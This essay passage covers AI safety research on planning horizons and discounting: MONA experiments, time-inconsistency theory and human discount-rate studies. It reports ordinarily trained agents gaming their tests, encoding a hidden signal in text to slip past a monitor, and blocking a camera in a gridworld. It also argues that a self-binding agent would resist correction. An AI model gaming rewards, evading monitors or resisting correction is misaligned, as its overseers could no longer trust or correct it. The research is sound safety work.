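In the test-driven development experiment, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. The reward for the tests depended on whether they were valid and correct, but not on how thoroughly they covered the problem. The reward for the code depended mainly on the share of the model's own tests that it passed, with a small penalty for length. The experiment used 649 problems for training and 500 for evaluation. Because the model was already good at these problems, the researchers prompted it to act as a bad programmer to leave room for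 improvement.

The researchers ran each method with ten random seeds, which vary the order of the data and the model's random choices. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agents were hacking strongly. On a problem that asked for a sorted list, one wrote the same test ten times, using a list already in order, and wrote a function that returned its input unchanged. The MONA agent called Python's sorting function. The agents that hacked earned more of the measured reward than the MONA agents but did worse on thorough tests that the researchers had held back.

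The loan experiment tested whether an agent would hide its reasoning from a monitor. The agent summarised a loan application, while a second model penalised any reference to the applicant's nationality. The agent then accepted or rejected the loan, seeing only its own summary. The researchers generated the applications so that nationality always predicted the rewarded decision, while cash flow, meaning whether income exceeded expenses, predicted it 70% of the time. A right answer earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 1, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 points.

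Across five seeds per method, the MONA agents scored roughly this maximum and the ordinary agents exceeded it. Neither group set off the monitor, whose average penalty stayed below 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1. To find out how the ordinary agents did it, the researchers changed only the nationality in each application. The ordinary agents' scores fell sharply, while the MONA agents' barely changed. The ordinary agents had encoded nationality in the tone of the summary. One described the same finances as a very low debt-to-income ratio for a Welsh applicant and as leaving very little disposable income for an English one.

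The monitor may not have caused this concealment. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the sign of its penalty, so it rewarded mentions of nationality, and the ordinary agent still hid the information in the tone. They think the model was already unlikely to mention nationality before training. The experiment shows that ordinary training can produce hidden signals between steps, but it is weaker evidence that penalising open signals causes agents to hide them.

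Both of these environments have only two steps. The third, Camera Dropbox, lets the horizon vary. An agent on a grid, usually four squares by four, earns 1 point for each box it pushes into a hole and loses 0.01 for each step it takes. A camera points at the hole, and the episode ends when it detects a box going in. The designers want one box in the hole, but the agent can earn more by blocking the camera with one box and then pushing both in.

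With a one-step horizon and perfect approval, the agent did what the designers wanted. As the horizon grew, it hacked more often by blocking the camera. With noisy approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to perform well, but even when the approval was very noisy, some horizon gave good performance without hacking. With no approval, the agent also needed a longer horizon to solve the task, though it hacked less than it did with very noisy approval. When blocking the camera took more boxes, the horizon could be longer and still be safe. An engineer who doesn't know what the hacks look like can't calculate the longest safe horizon in advance and would have to guess low.

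A neural network version gave the same contrast between the two methods. When MONA training started from an agent that already hacked every time, the agent learned to stop. This suggests that MONA changes what training rewards and doesn't only keep the agent from discovering the hack.

The gridworld test favours MONA because the researchers computed the approval from a policy that already solved the task as intended, which a real overseer would not have. They also tried a fourth environment, where they expected ordinary training to teach two agents to collude across a series of auctions. The agents experimented with collusion but never settled on it, so there was no hack for MONA to prevent.

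### Where the method stops working

MONA does not prevent hacks that take a single step. In the programming experiment, the model could have written code that recognised each test input and returned the expected answer. A chatbot that flatters its users is also hacking in one step, since each flattering reply earns its reward immediately.

The choice of step size is therefore the main safety decision. Farquhar and colleagues advise making a step no larger than the largest unit the overseer can evaluate accurately, and safely below the size at which the agent could do unacceptable damage in a single step. They admit that this limit may be severe and hard to find for a strongly superhuman agent. A designer can also lengthen the horizon without changing the step. The training objective then counts immediate rewards for a further M steps, adds the overseer's approval at the end, and gives no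 weight to later rewards. Farquhar and colleagues expect a longer horizon generally to produce a more capable agent with more room for multi-step hacks.

The overseer must also judge an action by whether it seems a good idea beforehand, not by how it turned out. To test what happens otherwise, the researchers had a separate, frozen copy of the model make the loan decision and used the result as approval for the summary. The agent soon learned to write summaries whose tone led the frozen model to use nationality in its decision. In the theorem's terms, approval that depends on outcomes restores the path from the action through later events to the reward. Overseers therefore can't use outcomes to make their approval more accurate, and if they used the actual final reward, MONA would become ordinary reinforcement learning again.

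Relying on foresight in this way can reduce performance. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. Its 37th move in their second game looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. Training with MONA would be unlikely to produce such a move, because an overseer would not have approved it. In Go this would be a loss with no benefit, since the rules define winning exactly. Where the reward is imperfect, a strategy the overseer can't understand may be either brilliant or a hack, and avoiding the hacks with MONA means losing the brilliant strategies too. In January 2025, the researchers judged that this trade was not yet worthwhile for most systems, because developers could still detect and correct their hacks.

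They also found that optimising over a longer horizon does not always earn more reward. In a three-step example, an agent that optimises one step ahead earns a total of 91, while one that optimises two steps ahead earns −91, because it chooses a path that looks better over two steps but is far worse afterwards. Only optimising over the full length guarantees the highest return.

The same irregularity affects safety, because an agent with a horizon of M steps could still carry out a longer hack if setting it up happened to be rewarded within M steps. Farquhar and colleagues therefore can't prove that a given horizon excludes all longer hacks, though they consider accidental discovery much less dangerous than deliberate search. Removing an incentive from training also doesn't guarantee which goals the trained system will have, since it may have acquired others elsewhere.

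### Google DeepMind's wider plan and later work

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, April 2025) sets out Google DeepMind's broader safety plan. Several people worked on both this plan and MONA. The main defences against misaligned systems in the plan's summary are better oversight and robust training, followed by monitoring and access controls in case training fails. A short planning horizon is not among them.

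Their reasoning does support part of the case for a short horizon. They see no fundamental barrier to AI surpassing human ability, and they expect supervision to become harder as systems further surpass their overseers. They also warn that using a monitor as a training signal may teach a system to hide bad behaviour. But they propose using AI in oversight to address the widening gap. If that worked, overseers could judge longer plans, and engineers who tie the horizon to what overseers can judge could safely extend it.

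Later work on MONA has not yet tested this. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) reproduces MONA in the gridworld and extends it to learned approval, but its pilot covered horizons of only 1 and 4 steps. To choose a horizon, an engineer would need a systematic test of longer horizons combined with approval of varying quality, which the paper leaves to future work. The paper also discusses medicine, self-driving cars and cyber defence as possible applications, and in each the hard part is constructing the approval. In medicine, for instance, an overseer would have to judge treatment steps across a very large range of patient conditions.

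### How this differs from copying the human curve

Supporters of an engineered horizon, like those who would copy the human discount curve, think an AI should forgo some distant gains and that a scheme is less attractive if its rewards come too late to count. But they want engineers to choose the horizon, because a human discount rate doesn't measure whether an overseer can understand a plan.

A human daily discount rate also has little effect on a software agent that may take thousands of steps in a day. If each step takes a minute and k = 0.013 per day, a reward at the end of a 50-step episode, the maximum length in Camera Dropbox, keeps more than 99.9% of its value. The agent's objective would be almost identical to that of ordinary reinforcement learning without discounting, so the human rate would give almost no protection against the hacks that MONA prevented and could discourage only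 schemes that take months or years.

Unlike the human discount curve, MONA gives rewards beyond its horizon no direct weight in training, however large they are. The agent can still act with foresight because the overseer considers long-term consequences when approving its actions. An agent with only the human curve must foresee those consequences itself, and its overseers have to hope they would approve of the distant rewards it still values.

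## The case for an agent that keeps to its plans

A hyperbolic curve that moves with the agent and a receding horizon can both lead an agent to abandon a plan even though it has learned nothing new. Lattimore and Hutter show that this dynamic inconsistency can cause extremely bad behaviour, and they recommend discount functions that rule it out. On their view, human discounting is a poor model for an AI, even if it would make the AI more short-sighted.

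### When plans stay fixed

Strotz imagined a person who plans how to consume a fixed stock of goods over some period and can revise the plan at any moment. He asked which discount functions would lead the person to confirm the original plan at every later date. If the weight given to a date depends only on how far away it is, the discount function must be exponential, meaning that it falls at a constant proportional rate. Someone who decides in 1956 how to divide consumption between 1957 and 1958 will still agree in 1957 only if the relative weight of the two years hasn't changed.

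Lattimore and Hutter extended this result to agents whose discount function can change in any way as they age. Write d_k(t) for the weight that the agent at time k gives to a reward arriving at time t. Their Theorem 13 states that plans stay fixed in every possible environment exactly when, for each k, there is a number α_k such that

d_k(t) = α_k × d_1(t) for every t from k onwards.

Each later set of weights must therefore be a rescaling of the first.

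One half of the proof is that multiplying all the weights by the same positive number multiplies the value of every plan by that number, so the best plan remains the best. The other half uses an environment that offers only a choice between an earlier reward and a later one, with sizes set so that the agent's first weights make them exactly equal in value. If the ratio between the two weights later changes, one reward becomes strictly better. A slight adjustment to the sizes then produces a choice that the agent would make one way at first and the other way later. Plans can therefore stay fixed only if the ratio stays the same for every pair of dates, which means that a single α_k applies to all the dates.

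The earlier choice between $100 on day 30 and $101 on day 31 fails this test, because hyperbolic discounting measured from the agent's present lowers day 31's weight relative to day 30's as day 30 approaches.

Exponential discounting follows from the theorem if the agent uses the same discount curve D every day and measures delay from that day. A reward that is n days away today will be n − 1 days away tomorrow. Tomorrow's weights must be a rescaling of today's, so D(n − 1) = αD(n), with the same α for every n. Since D(0) = 1, we get D(1) = 1/α, D(2) = 1/α² and, in general, D(n) = γ^n with γ = 1/α.

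The theorem also allows curves of any other shape if their weights stay attached to calendar dates, in which case α_k is always 1. Examples include a horizon with a fixed end date and a hyperbola permanently anchored to the agent's first day.

### A short horizon that postpones forever

An agent can be inconsistent over time without discounting hyperbolically. In an example from Lattimore and Hutter, an agent can either wait and get nothing or collect a reward, which it can do only once. The reward is 1/2 at the first step, 2/3 at the second, 3/4 at the third and so on. The agent has a receding horizon of two steps, so it gives full weight to the current step and the next one and ignores everything later.

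At the first step, the agent compares 1/2 now with 2/3 at the next step and decides to wait. At the second step, it compares 2/3 now with 3/4 at the next step and waits again. It always plans to collect the reward one step later, so it never collects it. A longer horizon doesn't help, because an agent with a 100-step horizon would always plan to collect at the last step of that horizon.

An agent that discounts exponentially with γ = 0.9 collects at the third step. At the first step, it values collecting at step one at 0.50, step two at 0.60, step three at 0.61 and step four at 0.58. When it reaches step three, it still ranks the options the same way.

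Holtman's planning agent also has a receding horizon, so this problem may affect engineered short horizons as well as the human curve. In this example, the designer can avoid the problem by discounting within the horizon. If the two-step agent gives the next step a weight of 0.9, then at the third step it compares 0.75 for collecting now with 0.72 for waiting, so it collects.

Lattimore and Hutter prove a more general result about small inconsistencies. They define an agent's regret as the value it loses, judged by its first set of weights, when its later selves depart from its first plan. This regret can't exceed a bound that depends on how much the weights change over time, so rounding errors in an exponential discount function do little harm, and neither does cutting the function off far enough in the future. However, the bound grows with the number of steps, and they construct a case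 in which the loss comes close to it.

They also note that game-playing programs often search to a fixed depth without serious trouble. They presume this is because most strategic games don't have rewards that keep growing while the player waits, as those in the example do.

### Procrastination in simulated agents

In *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AIμ Implementation*, Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues (2017) tested different discount functions on AIXIjs, a web platform for simulating general reinforcement learning agents. Their agent knew its environment, so it could learn nothing that would justify changing its plan. At each of 200 steps, it could take a reward of 4 or follow a path that gave no reward for five steps and 1,000 on the sixth. Taking the small reward throughout earned 792 in total, and following the path throughout earned 33,000.

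The researchers tried eleven hyperbolic discount rates (κ) from 1.0 to 3.0 per step. At ten of these values, the agent followed one policy throughout and never departed from its plans. At κ = 1.8, it departed from its plan at all 200 steps. Each time, it planned to take the small reward once more and then go for the reward of 1,000, but at the next step it made the same plan again. Exponential agents with γ between 0.1 and 1.0 never departed from their plans, when each action is compared with the plan made one step earlier.

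An agent with inconsistent preferences can therefore behave consistently for a long time if it doesn't face choices that expose the inconsistency. But the simulation is poor evidence about which discount rates cause trouble. The researchers report that the agent was far-sighted when κ was above 1.8 and short-sighted when it was below, yet a larger κ in their formula means steeper discounting. By that formula, an agent with κ = 1.8 should go straight for the 1,000, because it values that plan at about 100 and taking the 4 first at about 89. The planning algorithm was only approximate, and the code may have differed from the formula.

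### Naive, sophisticated and committed agents

An inconsistent agent's behavior depends on whether it foresees its own reversals. Consider a quasi-hyperbolic agent with β = 0.5 and δ = 1, which gives everything after today half weight and doesn't discount any further. It has a task that lowers its utility by 1 on the day it does the task and raises its utility by 1.5 the day after. Doing the task today is worth −1 + 0.5 × 1.5 = −0.25, while doing it tomorrow is worth 0.5 × (−1 + 1.5) = 0.25.

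Each day, a naive agent plans to do the task the next day. When that day comes, it faces the same numbers and puts the task off again, so it never does the task. Strotz calls this the "mañana effect".

A sophisticated agent knows that tomorrow's self will refuse to do the task, and it still won't do the task today, because doing so is worth −0.25. But it would give up as much as 0.25 in value today for a way to bind tomorrow's self. A committed agent follows the plan it made on the first day and does the task on the second.

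Foresight can still prevent waste when the agent has no way to bind itself. Skalse and Abate (2025) show this with the example of a gym membership in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*. Joining costs 1, exercising at the next step costs 16, and the benefit one step later is 30. A hyperbolic agent with k = 1 per step values the whole plan at −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1. Once it has joined, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so it would rather go home. The naive agent pays for the membership and doesn't use it, while the sophisticated agent foresees this and never joins. The committed agent, which Skalse and Abate call "resolute", joins and exercises. They prove that all three types of agent behave optimally, in the ordinary sense, when discounting is exponential.

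Lattimore and Hutter model a sophisticated agent as a game between its successive selves, each of which chooses one action according to its own weights. They look for a policy that no self would want to depart from when its turn comes. Under their assumptions, at least one such policy exists, but there may be several, so sophistication alone may not determine what the agent does.

The example with the growing reward has exactly two such policies, which are to collect at any odd-numbered step or to collect at any even-numbered step. The first self prefers to wait for the 2/3 if the second self is going to collect, and takes the 1/2 immediately if the second self is going to wait. A designer can't tell from the discount function alone which policy the agent will follow, and Lattimore and Hutter see this as another reason to avoid inconsistent discounting altogether.

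A committed agent avoids this problem, but it may keep to its original plan for too long. Lesmana and Pun (2021), in *A Subgame Perfect Equilibrium Reinforcement Learning Approach to Time-inconsistent Problems*, argue that a plan fixed at the start can work badly if the environment doesn't develop as the agent expected, especially over a long period. They would want an agent acting for a person to keep its plan open to re-evaluation. Their training method, which requires a finite horizon, looks for sophisticated policies by working backwards from the final step, so that each choice takes the later ones into account. An agent trained this way keeps to its plans because it only makes plans that its later selves will accept.

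### Would a hyperbolic agent rewrite itself?

People often claim that a capable hyperbolic agent would notice its reversals and turn itself into an exponential one. A sophisticated agent plausibly would notice them, since people already pay to bind themselves. Strotz mentions Christmas savings clubs with low rates of return, and says he had his own salary spread over twelve months instead of nine, although he could have used the interest.

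A software agent that could edit its own objective would have a more thorough method. It would pay about five cents today to make sure that it waits for the $101 on day 31. The gain is small, but one edit could settle every future choice of this kind.

The second part of the claim is wrong. Today's agent judges a possible successor by today's weights, so the ideal successor would keep using those weights, attached to the same calendar dates. A successor that discounts exponentially would also depart from today's plan, though in different choices. Strotz describes people who replace their natural discount curve with an exponential one, which he thinks parents and social pressure teach them to do, but he regards this as the second-best strategy for someone who can't bind himself. He says such a person would always prefer to bind himself in a world without uncertainty.

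Suppose the agent fixes its weights on day 0. On day T, what matters for its choices is the weight of a reward s days further away compared with the weight of an immediate one:

D(T + s) / D(T) = (1 + kT) / (1 + kT + ks) = 1 / (1 + k_T s), where k_T = k/(1 + kT).

This is another hyperbola, but its discount rate k_T falls as T grows. A reward loses half its value at a delay of 1/k_T, which equals 1/k + T. This delay lengthens by one day every day, whereas an exponential agent's stays constant. With k = 0.013, the delay is 77 days at the start, 442 days after a year and more than ten years after a decade.

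The agent doesn't have to value patience for this to happen. On day 0, it already treats a delay between two distant dates as less important than the same delay starting now. The edit makes its later selves apply that judgement when those dates arrive.

Lamont and colleagues simulated a similar kind of ageing with "power discounting", which gives a reward t steps after the agent's start a weight of t^(−1.01). The agent took the small reward for about 100 steps, then alternated between it and the large reward of 1,000, and finally went for the large one every time. By the researchers' measure, it never departed from its plans. Their formula and rewards imply that an exact planner would have gone for the large reward from the first step, so the simulation shows the direction of the change but doesn't reliably show its speed.

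### Growing more patient by surviving

An agent could become more patient in the same way without rewriting itself. *On hyperbolic discounting and uncertain hazard rates* (Sozou, 1998) traces the human discount curve to an unknown hazard rate. Its agent starts with an exponential distribution over hazard rates, with mean k. After T days without a loss, Bayes' rule gives another exponential distribution, with mean k/(1 + kT). From day T onwards, the agent therefore discounts with the same k_T as an agent that fixed its original weights to the calendar. It doesn't reverse its preferences and has no reason to bind itself.

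In *Uncertainty and Hyperbolic Discounting*, Dasgupta and Maskin conclude that Sozou's account can't explain familiar human procrastination. They borrow an example about tax returns from Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin. In February, most people would rather spend seven hours on their tax return on 1 April than eight hours on 15 April. As 1 April approaches, they want to postpone it. Sozou's agent would become more determined to do it on 1 April, because the longer the task has remained, the less likely it is to disappear in the next two weeks.

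Dasgupta and Maskin separate two meanings of hyperbolic discounting. The first is being more patient about a distant pair of dates than about a near pair, when considering both today. The second is changing one's mind about the same pair as it gets closer. Sozou explains only the first.

Halevy (2005), in *Diminishing Impatience*, shows that an agent can look more patient about distant choices than about near ones and still keep to its plans. The rate at which an agent discounts over time is the sum of its pure time preference, which is impatience apart from any risk, and the hazard that the reward will be lost. Halevy proves that a Bayesian agent keeps to its plans exactly when its pure time preference is exponential, whatever pattern the hazard follows. Such an agent will look more patient about distant choices if the hazard falls with delay.

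Even an actual change of mind can be reasonable. Dasgupta and Maskin imagine a blackbird that can watch either a raspberry bush or a blackberry bush further away. The blackberries are more nourishing but will probably ripen later, though either crop might ripen early. The bird may start by watching the blackberries, partly in the hope that they will be early. That hope fades as they stay unripe, and the raspberries may become the better choice. The switch would look like a preference reversal to an observer, but the bird benefits from it because it has learned something by waiting. An abandoned plan therefore does not prove that an agent is dynamically inconsistent.

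### What self-binding would do to a safety measure

If a designer uses the human curve to make an agent short-sighted, self-binding will gradually undo the effect. With k = 0.013, an agent that fixed its weights a year ago gives a reward two years away 38% of the weight of an immediate one, up from 9.5% at the start. To be attractive, a two-year scheme now needs to offer only about 2.7 times the reward of honest work today, down from about 10.5 times. The change would be much smaller for an agent that runs for a month, since its half-value delay would only grow from 77 to 107 days.

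Self-binding would also give the agent a reason to resist correction. If its developers later restarted its discount curve from the present, it would no longer follow the plan it had tried to protect, which would be a loss by its fixed weights. An exponential agent may also have reason to resist a change to its discount factor, but it has no reason to make such a change itself, whereas a sophisticated hyperbolic agent has a motive to tamper with its objective from the beginning.

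One reply is that the agent may be unable to rewrite itself, a restriction Trazzi and Yampolskiy recommend. This would help, but an agent can bind itself without changing its own code. It could sign a contract with a penalty, hand a task to another program or remove an option it expects to misuse later. Binding doesn't necessarily require sophisticated reasoning, either. Dasgupta and Maskin cite a 1972 experiment by Howard Rachlin and Leonard Green in which pigeons learned to commit themselves so that they couldn't switch to the impatient choice later.

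The agent might also remain naive, expecting to keep to its plans and seeing no need to bind itself. The designer would then have to accept unused gym memberships and endlessly postponed tasks, even if no outside trader exploited the reversals. An agent that predicts the world well also seems unlikely to stay permanently wrong about its own next choice, particularly after making the same mistake many times. Naivety seems most plausible in weaker systems, which are less dangerous anyway.

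A third reply is that people discount hyperbolically, or appear to, but show little interest in binding themselves. Halevy cites experimental evidence from Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Arijit Mukherji that demand for commitment devices is quite limited. Strotz thought people would bind themselves more often if they were less uncertain about their future tastes and opportunities, since uncertainty makes it valuable to keep options open. An AI in an uncertain world would have the same reason for caution, and the five cents it could gain in the example above might not be worth the lost flexibility.

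However, people may be indifferent to commitment because their apparent discounting comes mainly from risk or poor foresight. In that case, they may have no conflict with their future selves and nothing to gain from restricting their later choices. An AI built with a discount curve that restarts every day would have this conflict by design, so people's indifference is weak evidence about how such an AI would behave.

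### Short-sighted without reversals

A designer can make an agent short-sighted without making it inconsistent. An exponential agent with γ = 0.991 per day has the same half-value delay of 77 days as the hyperbolic agent, but it discounts distant rewards much more heavily. A reward a year away keeps 3.7% of its value, compared with 17.4% for the hyperbolic agent. For a reward two years away, the figures are 0.14% and 9.5%. A two-year scheme would have to offer the exponential agent a reward about 720 times as large as that of honest work today, and this would still be true after the agent had been running for ten years. Exponential discounting therefore discourages slow schemes more strongly than hyperbolic discounting does, and for longer.

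Preference reversals could sometimes be useful for safety, since a naive hyperbolic agent might keep putting off a takeover, as people put off unpleasant tasks. But this protection works only while the scheme's downsides are immediate and its reward is delayed. The agent might also abandon a scheme halfway, after it had done damage. An exponential agent would be more likely to finish a harmful plan once it had started, but its overseers would have a better chance of predicting its later actions from its current plan.

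Combining a consistent discount function with human goals is harder. A designer might use inverse reinforcement learning, which infers what someone wants from how they behave, to learn human goals and then have an exponential agent pursue them. Skalse and Abate prove that when a person discounts differently from the agent, the person's behaviour doesn't generally contain enough information for this, even with unlimited data from one environment and a known discount function.

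Suppose a person gives the next step half the weight of the present one. Adding 1 to an action's immediate reward and subtracting 2 from the reward at the next step doesn't change how much they value the action, because 1 − 2/2 = 0. If they have no choice to make at the next step, their behaviour won't change either. An exponential agent with γ = 0.99 would value the action 0.98 lower and might choose a different one. The designer couldn't tell from the person's behaviour which of the two sets of rewards to give the agent.

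## What horizon do the human data give?

A designer who wants to copy human discounting needs a value for k and evidence that the hyperbola is the right shape. The value used so far, 0.013 per day, comes from human control subjects on a 27-item questionnaire. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026) uses it as the human benchmark and reports that language models discount several times less steeply. Other experiments on people give very different figures.

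### How experimenters measure impatience

Kris Kirby, Nancy Petry and Warren Bickel published the questionnaire in 1999, in a study comparing heroin addicts with controls. Every item offers a smaller sum today or a larger one later. Each has a break-even k, at which the two offers are worth the same:

k = (later sum / sooner sum − 1) / delay in days.

The break-even k is 0.25 for a choice between $11 today and $30 in a week, and 0.00016 for a choice between $54 today and $55 in 117 days. Someone who waits for the $30 but takes the $54 has a k between the two, and the remaining items narrow the range. A person with k = 0.013 values the $30 at $27.50 today and the $55 at $21.82.

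The delays run from 7 to 186 days and the sums stay below $100, so any weight the curve gives to a reward a year or ten years away is an extrapolation.

The calculation also assumes that $200 is twice as good as $100. If the second $100 adds less satisfaction than the first, someone who is indifferent between $100 this year and $200 next year discounts next year's satisfaction by less than half. In 1996, Gretchen Chapman measured how much satisfaction her respondents got from different sums and found that their discount rates for satisfaction were much lower than their rates for dollars.

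In *Estimating Time Preferences from Convex Budgets*, Andreoni and Sprenger address this problem with convex time budgets, which let people divide money between an earlier and a later payment instead of choosing one or the other. Money left until later earns interest. Changing the interest rate shows how quickly extra money loses its appeal, and changing the payment dates shows how much people discount. Comparing budgets that start today with budgets that start later gives an estimate of β, which captures the extra weight on the present in quasi-hyperbolic discounting.

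Money has another drawback as a reward because people don't have to spend it when they get it. In theory, anyone who can save and borrow freely should pick whichever payment is worth more at the market interest rate, however impatient they are. Ned Augenblick, Muriel Niederle and Charles Sprenger (2015) therefore studied choices about work. Their participants divided tedious tasks, such as transcribing blurred Greek letters, between two dates. They chose once in advance and again when the first date arrived.

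With the second decision, the same people faced the same choice at two different times, which the older reversal experiments lacked. They put off more work when it was due immediately than they had planned to. The estimated β was about 0.89 for effort, compared with about 0.97 for money in a companion experiment. People with more present bias about work were more likely to want a binding commitment, so at least some of them seem to have foreseen their reversals.

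### How much the estimates disagree

Forty-two studies published between 1978 and 2002 implied annual discount rates ranging from −6% to infinity. The later studies agreed with each other no better than the earlier ones. Percoco and Nijkamp (2009), in *Estimating individual rates of discount*, analysed 44 experimental and field studies and found that a study's design had a decisive effect on its estimate. They concluded that meta-analysis of these rates has "low transfer value", which weighs against using an average human rate in an AI system.

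In *Individual Discount Rates* (2021), Matousek, Havranek and Irsova collected 927 estimates from 56 studies, with a mean of 80% a year and a median of 37%. They argue that selective reporting has inflated the mean. Noisy experiments sometimes produce negative rates and sometimes very high ones, but the negative rates are more obviously wrong. If researchers discard only those, the published average will be too high. Four statistical corrections gave means between about 15% and 33%, and Matousek and colleagues prefer 33% as the most conservative.

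They acknowledge two other possible explanations for the pattern. Experimenters may design their questions to measure low rates most precisely, and many experiments offer no choice that could reveal a negative rate. The correction is therefore uncertain, but even the uncorrected mean is far below the 475% annual rate implied by k = 0.013, at which $100 today is worth as much as $575 in a year.

The small sums and short delays in Kirby's questionnaire probably account for some of this gap, but higher stakes don't always make people patient. John Warner and Saul Pleeter studied more than 60,000 American servicemen who had to choose between a lump sum and an annuity when the military was shrinking. The annuity was generally the better choice for anyone with a discount rate below 17.5%, and the interest rate at the time was 7%. More than half of the officers and more than 90% of the enlisted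 personnel took the lump sum.

### The shape of the curve after the first year

Richard Thaler's 1981 experiment shows how a designer can go wrong by extrapolating from short delays to long ones. He asked people how much they would need to receive in a month, a year or ten years to make waiting as good as getting $15 now. The median answers were $20, $50 and $100. A hyperbolic discounter with k = 0.013 per day would ask for about $21, $86 and $727.

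The curve fits the answers of Thaler's subjects well at one month but badly at ten years. Their answers imply a weight of 0.15 on a reward ten years away, about seven times the 0.02 that the curve gives. An AI with k = 0.013 would give much less weight to the distant future than Thaler's subjects did. This would suit the safety proposal, but the designer could no longer claim to have copied human discounting.

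These answers show discount rates falling with delay, as in hyperbolic discounting, but comparisons between studies support a decline only in the short run. Among studies published up to 2002, those with longer time horizons found lower rates, but this pattern disappeared when the analysis left out horizons of a year or less. A quasi-hyperbolic curve, in which the rate drops early and then stays constant, would fit these comparisons at least as well as a hyperbola.

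Daniel Read questioned even the early decline. In 2001, he asked people about a 24-month delay and about the three eight-month periods that make it up. The rates for the three periods were about equal, so impatience didn't fall with distance. But the three periods together produced more discounting than the single 24-month question. Read called this subadditive discounting. People's answers depend on how the experimenter divides up the time, and no discount function can reproduce that.

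Meta-analyses of β show the initial drop more clearly. *Meta-Analysis of Present-Bias Estimation using Convex Time Budgets* (Imai, Rutter and Camerer, 2021) examined 220 estimates from 28 articles and found that people are present-biased on average. Matousek and colleagues report that the average β in that literature is between 0.95 and 0.97. The type of reward accounted for most of the variation between studies, although correcting for selective reporting weakened this effect.

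A larger and more recent study, *A meta-analysis of quasi-hyperbolic discounting* (Cheung, Tymula and Wang, 2025), combined 86 studies and found stronger present bias for non-monetary rewards than for money. It estimated β at 0.938 for money (95% confidence interval 0.905 to 0.972) and 0.750 for non-monetary rewards (0.643 to 0.857). Present bias for effort was stronger than for money but weaker than for rewards such as real consumption.

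Ignoring δ, someone with β = 0.938 would prefer $100 now to anything below about $107 in the next period. With β = 0.750, that threshold would be about $133. The value of 0.6 that Laibson plotted in 1997 therefore looks too low, especially for money. More importantly for safety, β discounts a scheme's reward by the same factor whether the reward arrives in the next period or in two years, so any protection against slow schemes has to come from δ.

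### How the reward changes the rate

People also discount large sums less than small ones. In another set of Thaler's questions, respondents were indifferent on average between $15 now and $60 in a year, between $250 and $350, and between $3,000 and $4,000. The k calculated from these pairs is 0.0082 per day for the smallest sum and 0.0009 for the largest, a ninefold difference.

This magnitude effect is a problem for the safety proposal. The rewards that designers most want an AI to ignore, such as those from seizing power, would be extremely large by the AI's own standards. Human choices over $11 and $30 are a poor guide to how people would discount such large rewards, but the trend suggests they would discount them less. An AI that copied human behaviour faithfully would need a k that falls as the reward grows, so it would be most patient about the schemes with the highest stakes.

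People tend to discount losses less than gains. Thaler asked people how much they would pay to settle a traffic fine later, and their answers implied much lower discount rates than their answers about gains. In many studies, a substantial proportion of people would rather take a loss immediately than later. An agent that applied the discount curve for gains to penalties as well would therefore give distant penalties less weight than people do.

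The wording of a question can matter almost as much. George Loewenstein found that people who expected to receive a video recorder in a year would pay $54 on average to get it at once, but people who expected it at once wanted $126 to wait a year. Matousek and colleagues find that people are less patient about health than about money, and that laboratory experiments and student samples produce higher discount rates. They find no systematic difference between real and hypothetical rewards.

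Some of this measured impatience is a response to circumstances. Gideon Keren and Peter Roelofsma offered one group 100 florins immediately or 110 in a month, and 82% took the smaller sum. When they gave another group the same choice but with only a 50% chance of receiving whichever payment they chose, 39% chose the earlier one. A guaranteed immediate payment seems to have an appeal that has little to do with waiting and that disappears when both payments are risky.

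In a 1989 experiment, Uri Benzion, Amnon Rapoport and Joseph Yagil told subjects who had lived through three-digit inflation to imagine that a "financially solid" institute owed them money but was temporarily short of funds. Both the inflation and the shortage gave the subjects good reasons to want their money soon, even if they didn't mind waiting. We therefore can't tell how much of the resulting discount rates, which ranged from 9% to 60% a year, came from impatience. An AI that adopted these rates would also import the effects of inflation and unreliable debtors.

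### Impatience or difficult arithmetic

Benjamin Enke, Thomas Graeber and Ryan Oprea argue that much of the hyperbolic pattern comes from the difficulty of valuing delayed rewards. They gave people problems with the same mathematical structure as a delayed payment but without the delay. A sum shrank by a fixed percentage several times, and participants said what the result was worth to them, knowing they would receive the money immediately.

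The correct valuations follow an exponential curve. If $100 loses 4% of its remaining value each round, for example, it is worth $96 after one round and about $61 after twelve. People's valuations instead fell too steeply at first and too slowly later, as they do in experiments on waiting. People who made larger errors in these problems, were less sure of their answers, or answered the same question inconsistently also showed more of the usual anomalies when choosing between payments on real dates.

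This mechanism differs from the noisy forecasts of Gabaix and Laibson, whose agents are unsure how good a future event will be. Here the participants know exactly what the reward is but struggle to work out its value. But the same objection to copying the curve applies. A computer can calculate 0.96 to the twelfth power without error, so it would be odd to make it behave as if it couldn't.

The argument is strongest for choices about money, where people can miscalculate. It seems to explain the work experiment less well, because people there divided the same tasks twice, a simple decision, and changed their minds in a predictable direction. Present bias about effort and consumption may be a real preference even if most of the hyperbolic discounting in monetary choices is not.

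### One curve from many people

Even if we could measure discounting perfectly, we would still have to choose whose curve to copy. Ruggeri, Panin and colleagues (2022), in *The globalizability of temporal discounting*, surveyed 13,629 people in 61 countries. They first offered a choice between about 10% of the average monthly household income now and 110% of that sum in a year. In the United States, this meant $500 or $550. People who took the $500 were then offered larger later sums, up to $750, and those who waited were offered smaller ones, down to $505. The survey repeated the questions with payments instead of gains, and with a full month's income.

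All the choices were hypothetical. The researchers scored each person's answers from 0 to 19, with higher scores meaning more discounting. National averages ran from 7.1 in Japan to 14.1 in Argentina, but differences between countries explained at most 20% of the variation in scores. Discounting was stronger in poorer countries, more unequal countries and countries with very high inflation.

About 54% of participants showed at least one of the anomalies that the survey tested. The most common was discounting gains more than losses, at 40.1%, so no more than that share showed present bias. This isn't strong evidence that most people lack present bias, because the survey compared the coming year with the year after, and a comparison that coarse could easily miss a preference for having things today.

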